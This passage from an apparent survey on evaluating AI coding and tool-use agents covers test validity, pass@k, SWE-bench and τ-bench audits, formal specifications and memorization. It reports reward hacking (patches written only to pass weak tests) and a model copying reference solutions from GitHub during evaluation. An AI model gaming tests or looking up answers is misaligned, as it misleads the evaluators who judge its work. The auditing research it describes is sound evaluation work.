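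The inputs can also be invalid. Some competition problems ask for an ordering of tasks in which each task comes after those it depends on. If a test contains two tasks that depend on each other, no correct answer exists. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a validator program for each problem to check whether inputs meet the stated constraints. Of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, an older collection, only 67.1% passed.

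The ordering problem usually has many valid answers, so comparing the output with a single stored answer would reject most correct programs. Grading it requires a special checker that reads the input and the output and tests whether the ordering respects every dependency. The checker can also be wrong, since it may fail to check that each task appears exactly once or may reject an unusual but valid answer.

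A property test checks something that must hold for every output, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer. For instance, the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime, so the evaluator can multiply random pairs and require the answer `False`. The faulty function fails on the pair 11 and 13. But a function that always returns `False` passes this test, so the evaluator also needs to test some known primes.

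Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches faults. The evaluator plants small faults in a correct solution, such as changing `<=` to `<`, and counts how many of the altered programs fail at least one test. A standard prime checker tries each divisor *d* while `d * d <= n`. With `<` instead, it reports 4 as prime, and a test on 4 catches the fault. Tests on every number from 1 to 120 would catch this and most other small changes, but a function that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors would still pass, even though it wrongly reports 121 as prime. Mutation testing can miss this kind of gap because planted faults resemble slips in a correct method, while a model may use a wrong method.

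### Scoring several attempts with pass@k

Benchmarks often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes. The evaluator draws *n* programs from the model, where *n* is at least *k*, and finds that *c* of them pass. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the *n* programs, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. The share with at least one pass is therefore

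pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If 3 of 10 programs pass and *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 programs, and 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. If fewer than *k* programs failed, every choice includes a pass and the value is 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

The formula above is correct on average because any *k* of the *n* programs are themselves *k* independent attempts. If the model's true pass rate is *p*, each such group contains at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and averaging over all the groups leaves this expected value unchanged. Substituting the observed pass rate of 3/10 for *p* is simpler and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

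Weak tests can inflate pass@*k* severely when *k* is large. Suppose a model cannot solve a task, but the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs. Its expected pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 40% and pass@100 is over 99%.

### How accurate benchmark tests are

HumanEval had about ten tests per task. In 2023, Liu and colleagues' EvalPlus increased this roughly 80-fold, to an average of 764. For each task, ChatGPT proposed about 30 inputs, and a program altered them to produce up to 1,000 more. The team corrected the reference solutions and used them to compute the expected outputs. Across 26 models, the new tests reduced pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, in relative terms. With one attempt per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models overtook ChatGPT.

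The project also compared ways of choosing a small set of tests. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on a set that ran every branch of the code covered by the full suite, and 82.9% on a set chosen to catch planted faults. It scored 78.7% on a set chosen to catch wrong programs written by other models, which is much closer to its 76.2% on the full suite, so collecting real wrong programs is worth the effort.

Later projects did this on a larger scale with competition problems, for which websites hold millions of submissions with known verdicts. The sites keep their official tests secret, so benchmark designers must write their own. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million submissions against the CodeContests tests. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs, mainly because of invalid inputs and missing special checkers.

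*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removed invalid inputs and repaired the checkers before measuring several collections on 2,000 problems, half of which needed a special checker.

| Tests | Wrong programs accepted, ordinary problems | Correct programs rejected, ordinary problems | Wrong programs accepted, special checker | Correct programs rejected, special checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
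| CodeContests | 24% | 1% | 22% | 15% |
| HardTests | 21% | 2% | 25% | 13% |
| TACO | 16% | 4% | 15% | 17% |
| CodeContests+ | 14% | 4% | 16% | 3% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

CodeContests looks much better here than in Wang and colleagues' study because Shi and colleagues had already removed its invalid inputs. The last row comes from an AI agent that read individual programs and looked for inputs that would break them. Experts examined 600 of the agent's inputs and found all of them valid. Since the agent targeted programs from the same collection, its tests may catch a smaller share of new mistakes.

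The stronger tests changed model scores only slightly. GPT-5-Mini fell from 78.4% to 76.7% and Gemini 3 Flash from 78.6% to 76.5%, which reversed their order. Most of these models' programs were correct, so even a high rate of accepting incorrect programs affected few results.

Adding tests tends to lower scores, as *OJBench* (2025) found for every model it examined, but a lower score is not always more accurate. Chambon and colleagues point out that when a program fails a newly added test, the test may be invalid, the program's earlier label may be wrong, or the problem itself may be unsuitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines such failures on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each in the original version and about 105 in an extended one. Of the programs rewarded in training that passed the original tests and failed the new ones, the audit confirmed a real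 error in only 47.57%. Counting every new failure as a false acceptance by the old tests could therefore overstate the number of false acceptances by about a factor of two.

Tests therefore need checking against both correct and wrong programs. The tests in the competition benchmark *AetherCode* (2025) accept every correct program its developers collected and reject every wrong one. A new program can still fail in a way that none of the collected programs did.

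### When models write the tests

Models can write tests quickly, but many of these tests reject correct code. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that only 35% to 51% of one model's tests were valid on the BigCodeBench benchmark, and 54% to 73% of another model's tests were valid on the LBPP benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of changes to existing codebases in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the known correct change.

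Some defects in generated tests, such as a failure to compile, are easy to notice. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found only about 40% to 50% of generated tests usable, partly because many did not compile. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), four models wrote 14,320 tests, of which 72.1% compiled and ran successfully. A wrong expected value is more dangerous because the test runs normally and makes a correct program look faulty.

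A model that writes tests by reading the program can make the opposite mistake. Given the faulty prime checker, it might record `True` as the expected answer for 121. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, notes that generated tests can agree with a faulty program in this way.

Wang and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, avoid both problems by having the model write only the inputs, or a program that generates them, and running a trusted solution to get the outputs. If there is no trusted solution, the evaluator can compare the tests with several candidate programs and discard the tests that disagree with them, as *Consistency Meets Verification* proposes. This removes many invalid tests but keeps those that share a mistake with the candidates.

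### Proving a program against a formal specification

A finite set of tests can't cover every possible *n*, but a proof can. The evaluator writes a formal specification of the allowed inputs (preconditions) and what must be true of the output (postconditions). A verifier then checks a proof that the program meets the postconditions on every allowed input, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof of a theorem. For the prime checker, the postcondition is that the function returns `True` exactly when *n* is at least 2 and has no divisor from 2 to *n* − 1. The faulty function can't be proved correct because it fails at 121.

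Xie and colleagues' VeriContest, released in May 2026, has 1,006 competition problems in Rust, with proofs for the Verus verifier. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems in a single attempt and a correct specification for 57.16%. When given the right code and specification, it wrote a correct proof for 13.82%. It produced all three correctly for 6.76%.

The proof figure understates what models can do with feedback. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% after up to ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used a similar repair loop with another verifier, Dafny, and completed 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. As models get better at writing proofs, the main risk becomes a flawed specification.

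A specification can be too loose. Suppose the one for the prime checker requires only that if the function returns `False` for a number *n* of at least 2, then *n* has a divisor between 2 and *n* − 1. The faulty function meets this requirement because it rejects such a number only after finding a divisor, so a verifier would accept the proof. But the specification doesn't require a number to be prime when the function returns `True`. A precondition that no input can meet is even worse because every program then passes, as *VerusEval* (2026) points out. A specification can also be too strict and reject correct programs. Papers discuss these two faults under the names "soundness" and "completeness", but *VerusEval* uses the words in the opposite senses to Xie and colleagues.

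Careful reading of a specification can miss such gaps. After expert review, Xie and colleagues converted most of their postconditions into programs and ran them on deliberately wrong outputs, which exposed 60 postconditions that were too loose. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. Its specification accepted [−9, −8]. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found flaws in 16 of the 188 reference specifications in another benchmark, VERINA. In the same work, property tests caught errors in two generated specifications that a model grader had approved.

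The risk grows when the model that writes the program also writes the specification. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), Kimi-K2.7-Code's Rust programs passed verification as often with the model's own specifications as with reference ones, but the share that both passed and covered the task's requirements was 34 percentage points lower with the model's own.

Specifications like these also leave out running time and memory use. A verified prime checker may divide by every smaller number and take far too long on 1,000,000,007. VeriContest therefore requires a complete answer to pass both the verifier and ordinary tests within the time limit.

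## Grading a change to an existing codebase

A fix in one file of an existing codebase can break something in another, so an evaluator has to check whether the change solves the reported problem and whether everything else still works.

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern for most benchmarks of this kind. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each task, the designers took an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the pull request that resolved it, which is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers accepted. A task consists of

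- the text of the issue,
- a snapshot of the project's code from before the fix,
- issue tests, which fail on the snapshot and must pass after the model's change, and
- regression tests, which pass on the snapshot and must still pass afterwards.

The model reads the issue, explores the code and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. It never sees the tests. The harness applies the patch to a copy of the snapshot, adds the test files from the pull request, runs them and reads the log. The patch passes only if every test in both groups passes. The harness can also misread the log. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified changed when the program that reads the log was corrected as part of UTBoost, a project to strengthen SWE-bench.

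The developers wrote the issue tests to confirm one particular existing fix. The tests can therefore reject a correct patch that works differently, or accept a wrong patch that the developers didn't anticipate.

### Tests that reject correct changes

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Experts reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three experts on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of what this review missed.

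The task pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, so that an argument declared as `a: str = None` appears as a string. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails, because the import fails before any test can run.

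The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds the numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developers' pull request resolved this issue and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the model receives only the first. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

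Both examples come from an audit OpenAI published in February 2026, which covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In 26, the tests checked behavior that nobody had asked for, as in sympy-18199. The other seven had various problems.

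The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit, which models kept failing. An unfair test is one reason a model keeps failing a task, so the figure can't be taken as the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks found to have unfair tests make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not check the 362 tasks outside its sample.

To estimate the share of unfair tasks in the full set, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models judged that some would fail in 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified as fair or unfair, the pair caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Those were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

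The researchers then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the issue tests. Of these, 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong, and Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gains in score as upper limits.

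A patch that fails a test may be wrong, so the best evidence that the test is faulty is a correct patch that it rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required such evidence in an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. For each suspicious test, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. The audit concluded that the tests reject correct work in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. Models still had to judge whether each alternative patch met the description, and in 128 of the 1,091 tasks only one of the two model families upheld the verdict.

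### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

In its February report, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks need larger changes, often across several files, and add written requirements to the original issue. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then also audited those 731 tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed a judgment before using the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks,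 or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Unlike the 59.4%, this is an estimate for a whole set, although neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. It also counts a task as "broken" whether its tests reject correct patches or are so weak that incomplete patches pass. Weak tests were the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and for 4.1% according to the agent review.

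*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original set, but 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example so that the harness ran the relevant tests instead of every test in the project. The 66% and OpenAI's 30% therefore measure different things.

When a test checked something the instructions left out, the team usually kept the test and added the requirement to the instructions. In one task, a program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but models that followed the instructions returned "Sample.app". After the team added that the program should drop the extension, five systems solved the task, which none had solved in its original version. To check each repair, an engineer who had seen neither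 the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

Adding a requirement to the task keeps the test strict but also shows the model what the test checks. When a test depends on how the reference patch is written, the added requirement would reveal the solution, and Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. Loosening the test, as Aggarwal and Hu did, leaves the task unchanged but may allow wrong patches to pass.

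### Tests that accept wrong changes

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that the project's other tests cover. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three coding systems, and 68 of them failed.

Other researchers have written new tests. UTBoost used a model to generate them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) targeted code that the existing tests did not reach, as well as plausible but wrong patches that a model had written for the purpose. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wrote separate tests for each patch, based on the requirements in the task description. The table shows how many passing patches each approach rejected on SWE-bench Verified.

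| Further tests | Passing patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's generated tests | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| All of the developers' existing tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Tests written for each patch from the requirements | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-ABS's tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The patches come from different systems, which explains some of the spread. But UTBoost and SWE-ABS examined the same 11,041 patches, so the large difference between their results comes from the tests. The tests UTBoost added caught wrong patches in 10 of the 500 tasks, and those SWE-ABS added caught them in 251.

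Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. SWE-ABS uses the reference patch when generating tests, and Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to that patch. They revised these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks would have lowered the count to 1,683, or 15%. They report 53 out of 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not of correct patches.

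Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. The task django-10973 is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches skip this step, so they work for ordinary passwords but fail if the password was entered as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, although their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

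Wang and colleagues generated tests that showed 29.6% of the passing patches behaving differently from the reference. They inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because the issue didn't specify the correct behavior. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, which rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was turned off. The patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

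As in proof grading, errors in the two directions partly cancel out in a total score. SWE-ABS's tests lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified by 14.6 points on average. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the median score in their top 30 by 9 points. The two top-30 lists may differ, and both figures could be too high. The rankings are less stable than the totals, since all 30 submissions changed rank in one study and 28 did in the other.

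These studies examined patches from systems that were trying to fix the bug. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept a patch written to pass without solving the issue. On SWE-bench Verified, 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted such a patch that behaved differently from the reference. When a stronger model wrote the patches, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Different behavior isn't always wrong, and the rates are 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs described in the issue count. The 49 tasks come from two projects, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

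Weak tests are also common in SWE-Bench Pro. Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of 751 passing patches on the original version. The repaired version has fewer unfair tests, but Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with weak tests instead of writing better tests, and some weak tests remain. Rajan found that the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the repaired tasks, but the share of its patches that are fully correct may be lower.

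### Would the maintainers accept the change?

A project's maintainers review a pull request before they merge it into the official code. METR used this kind of review as a second standard. It had four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

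Reviewers also disagree about human work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches merged would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automated ones, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

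METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the sample covers 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers could not use their projects' usual automated checks, and they might have recognized some of the human patches.

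METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one. This result seems to conflict with the audits of unfair tests, but the sample was small and not random, and a working patch with poor style would still have counted as a rejection.

The 68% figure shows that mergeability differs from correctness. The maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches, but it is unlikely that a third were wrong, since the projects had already merged them all. METR's reasons for rejection help to separate incorrect patches, which break other code or don't fix the issue, from patches that work but are wordy or ignore the project's conventions.

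A single merge rate can hide progress for the same reason. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, METR found little change in the share of patches that maintainers would merge, but many failures moved from "fails the tests" to "poor code quality". Someone who just needed a bug fixed would have noticed the improvement, even though maintainers would have sent back about as many patches. If the user asked for a change that is ready to merge, code quality is part of the task. Otherwise, the evaluator should report code quality separately.

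### Tests, reviewers or both

Tests are the practical choice for comparing many models because they take few resources to run and give nearly the same result every time. Like the tests for self-contained programs, they need checking against both correct and wrong solutions. The correct solutions should include at least one patch by someone who hasn't seen the reference solution, as in the blind check for SWE-Bench Pro. The previous section's methods for generating tests also apply here, but each new test must check something that the issue or the project's documented behavior requires.

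Expert reviewers can notice a broken feature that no test covers, but they often disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed on only 118 patches. A review therefore needs more than one reader, written reasons and an "uncertain" option. Wang and colleagues needed the "uncertain" option for two-thirds of their sample.

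Model reviewers are cheaper, but their results vary with the procedure. On DeepSWE, a benchmark whose designers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid weak ones, a model review by Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of 2,848 passing patches, while Rajan's judged only 12 of 1,344 (under 1%) wrong. Differences between the patches are very unlikely to explain the gap. Yao and colleagues searched each patch for any requirement it might violate, and a long task offers many chances to find one. Neither figure should count as DeepSWE's error rate until people have checked a sample of the disputed patches.

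A model's opinion is more useful when it comes with a test that anyone can run. Yao and colleagues reject a patch only if it fails a test that the reference passes and a second model confirms that the task description requires the tested behavior. Running the test matters because a model can misjudge what the test will catch. In Rajan's audit, a model judged whether new tests would block particular wrong patches. Of its 42 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 16 were wrong, even though a filter had already removed tests that the reference failed.

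For an important decision, such as whether to let an agent change a company's code, the evaluator can run the tests and then have people review a sample of both passing and failing patches.

### Memorized solutions

The issues and fixes in these benchmarks are public, and models may have seen them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many.

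A memorized patch that fixes the bug is still correct, so a grader is right to accept it. But the score is not evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug. Wu and colleagues therefore treat memorization and weak tests as problems that need separate checks.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test by supplying details that the issue leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had not memorized this detail would probably have failed.

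Looking up the answer during the test is easier to prevent. Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The team now allows connections only to the model and removes later changes from the project's history, but these measures cannot remove what a model learned in training. All of the public fixes are older than the models on the V2 leaderboard.

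Evaluators can reduce the problem by using private code or issues that arose after a model's training data ends. SWE-Bench Pro includes tasks from 18 companies' private repositories for this purpose. A model may score lower on new tasks because it memorized the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Comparing the two scores is more informative if people have rated the difficulty of both sets, or if evaluators also test a model whose training data ends before either set appeared. If that older model scores about the same on both, a drop in the newer model's score is more likely to be due to memorization.

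## Checking tool calls and the state they leave behind

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's dentist appointment to Friday at 3 pm and to say whether the new time clashes with anything. The assistant can use calendar functions such as `list_events`, `create_event` and `move_event`. An evaluator would ask six questions about the assistant's work.

| Question | How the assistant could fail |
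|---|---|
| Did it use a tool when it needed one? | It answers without opening the calendar |
| Did it choose the right tool? | It calls `create_event`, which leaves the Thursday appointment in place |
| Did it supply the right arguments? | It picks the wrong Friday |
| Did it complete the task? | `move_event` returns an error and the assistant gives up |
| Did it leave everything else alone? | It deletes a meeting to make room |
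| Did it tell the user the truth? | It reports no clash when there is one |

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates whether a tool is needed, which function to call and what arguments to pass. An evaluator can judge all three by comparing the model's calls with reference calls. The evaluator must check the calendar's end state to see whether the appointment moved and whether anything else changed, and must compare the response with what the tools returned to judge whether it is truthful.

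### Matching a call with a reference

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used benchmark that grades many of its items by matching calls. Each item contains a request and descriptions of one or more functions. The grader parses the model's output into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments and their values. It then checks that

- the function name is the expected one,
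- the call includes every required argument and no unknown ones,
- each value has the right type, and
- each value is on a list of accepted values for that argument.

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark, notes that parsing handles reordered arguments and formatting differences but still enforces strict types.

For the dentist appointment, the reference might accept only `"e17"` as the event's ID and `"2026-06-12T15:00"` as the new start. An optional third argument, `notify`, controls whether the calendar emails the clinic. The reference accepts `false` or no value for it.

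| Call | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| `move_event(start="2026-06-12T15:00", event_id="e17")` | Accept | Yes |
| `move_event(event_id="e17", start="2026-06-12T15:00", notify="false")` | Reject, because `notify` is text instead of a true/false value | Usually, since some programs treat any non-empty text as true |
| `move_event(event_id="e17", start="2026-06-12T15:00:00")` | Reject, because the start is not on the list | No, if the calendar accepts times with seconds |

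The designer could add the third call's start time to the list, but the same moment can also be written with a time zone or in UTC. A grader that converts both values to a moment in time would handle all these forms.

Longer lists can also let wrong calls through. Suppose the function takes a time zone as well, and the user is in Paris, where 3 pm in June is 1 pm UTC. The designer accepts 15:00 or 13:00 as the time and Paris or UTC as the zone. If the grader checks each argument separately, it will accept 15:00 UTC, which is two hours late. To prevent this, the designer needs to list the accepted combinations of time and zone.

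Some requests need several calls. If the user also wants to cancel Monday's lunch, the model can make the two calls in either order, so the grader checks whether each call can be paired with a different reference call. The response fails if a call is missing or extra. Ignoring the order is safe only when the calls are independent. For example, a model that needs an event's ID to move the event must look up the ID first.

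When an argument has several valid values, *MCPAgentBench* (2025) compares only the tool names. This avoids rejecting a correct start time written in an unfamiliar format, but it would also accept a call that moved the appointment to the wrong day.

### When not to call a tool

BFCL also includes irrelevance items, in which none of the available functions can help. If the user asks for the weather in Oslo and the model has only calendar functions, the model should not call any of them. A program can easily check that the response contains no call, but a response that makes up a temperature would also pass. A model that never uses tools would get full marks on these items, so the score on them is informative only alongside the score on items that need a call.

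When2Call, a benchmark from 2025, tests this decision in more detail. Depending on the case, the model should make a call, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't do the job. For example, if a user asks to move Thursday's dentist appointment and has two that day, the assistant should ask which one. A grader that only checks for a call would give this question the same score as a refusal.

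Too few tool calls can be as serious a problem as too many. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that require outside information. OpenAI's o3 Pro passed 44.5% of the tasks, and in 40.1% of its failures it called no tools.

### Comparing the end state

τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, and its successor τ²-bench grade customer-service agents mainly by the end state. A language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written company policy and use tools that read or change a simulated database. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

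For a retail or airline task, the harness runs the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The agent may also have to tell the customer something specific, such as a price the customer must pay (*Counsel*, 2026). A program checks whether the expected text appears in the agent's messages. The agent must pass both checks (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

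Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle but keep the lamp from the same order, and asks how much she will get back. The reference action is to return the kettle, and the expected text is "45".

- An agent that returns both items fails, because the database differs from the reference.
- An agent that returns only the kettle but never mentions the $45 refund fails the text check.
- An agent that searches for the order in an unusual way passes, because searching doesn't change the database.
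- An agent that first reads a stranger's order also passes, for the same reason.

Comparing whole databases catches any unwanted change that remains at the end, but it doesn't show what data the agent read improperly or the order of events. For example, if company policy requires the customer's consent before a return, an agent that asks after processing the return leaves the same database as one that asks first.

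Barres and colleagues therefore allow three further kinds of check. A program can test one condition of the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service. A natural-language condition can specify what should happen in the conversation, such as the agent diagnosing the cause of the problem. The harness can also require particular actions to appear in the trace. Each task uses whichever checks suit it.

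The telecom tasks are graded only by conditions on the final state. In these tasks the customer also has tools and must, for example, turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. The designers wrote small faults with known solutions, combined them into 2,285 tasks, and drew the 114 from those. For each task, a program confirmed that the conditions hold after the full solution and that the problem remains until every step is complete, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass.

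The simulated customer can also cause errors. Barres and colleagues found that it made mistakes in 40% of retail simulations, and mistakes critical to the task in 12%. In telecom, where the customer's tools limit what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. If the customer asks for the wrong item and the agent complies, the database will end up in the wrong state and the harness will record the failure as the agent's.

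### Faulty references and their repair

The database comparison is reliable only if the reference actions are correct. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. In one retail task, the reference actions exchanged a product for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In an airline task, they gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both tasks.

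The team estimates that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. It also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were too vague. In some of these, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the references and clarified the instructions. For some tasks they also accepted several outcomes, such as a booking with either no bags or three free bags. The table shows average scores over three runs.

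| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. Part of each gain may come from the clearer instructions, which help the agent as well as the grader. With 50 airline tasks, small differences between models mean little, but gains of 34 points for one model and 9 for another differ too much to treat the faults as harmless noise.

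Cuadron and colleagues also compared the number of state-changing calls each agent made with the number in the reference. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the original airline tasks, each additional call of difference was associated with a 96% reduction in the odds of success. For calls that only read information, the reduction was 19%. The grading method accounts for some of this gap, because only state-changing calls can alter the database that the harness compares. Mistakes in state-changing calls also matter more to customers.

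Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, and it offers the remaining 26 as a subset. Some of the excluded tasks have wrong references, and some have dates in the past that make the requested action impossible.

Sierra has repaired the tasks themselves. Its *𝜏³-Bench* credits Amazon's audit and contributions from users, including Anthropic, for many of the corrections. The documentation for Sierra's *τ-Bench* reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks, which remove wrong expected actions, clarify instructions and correct impossible constraints. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the new version dates from March 2026, and the maintainers have marked the original code as outdated. Scores from before and after the repair are not comparable, even when both are called τ-bench scores.

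### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed with every customer, not just once in several attempts. τ-bench therefore reports pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. By contrast, pass@*k*, which coding benchmarks use, is the chance that at least one does. If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

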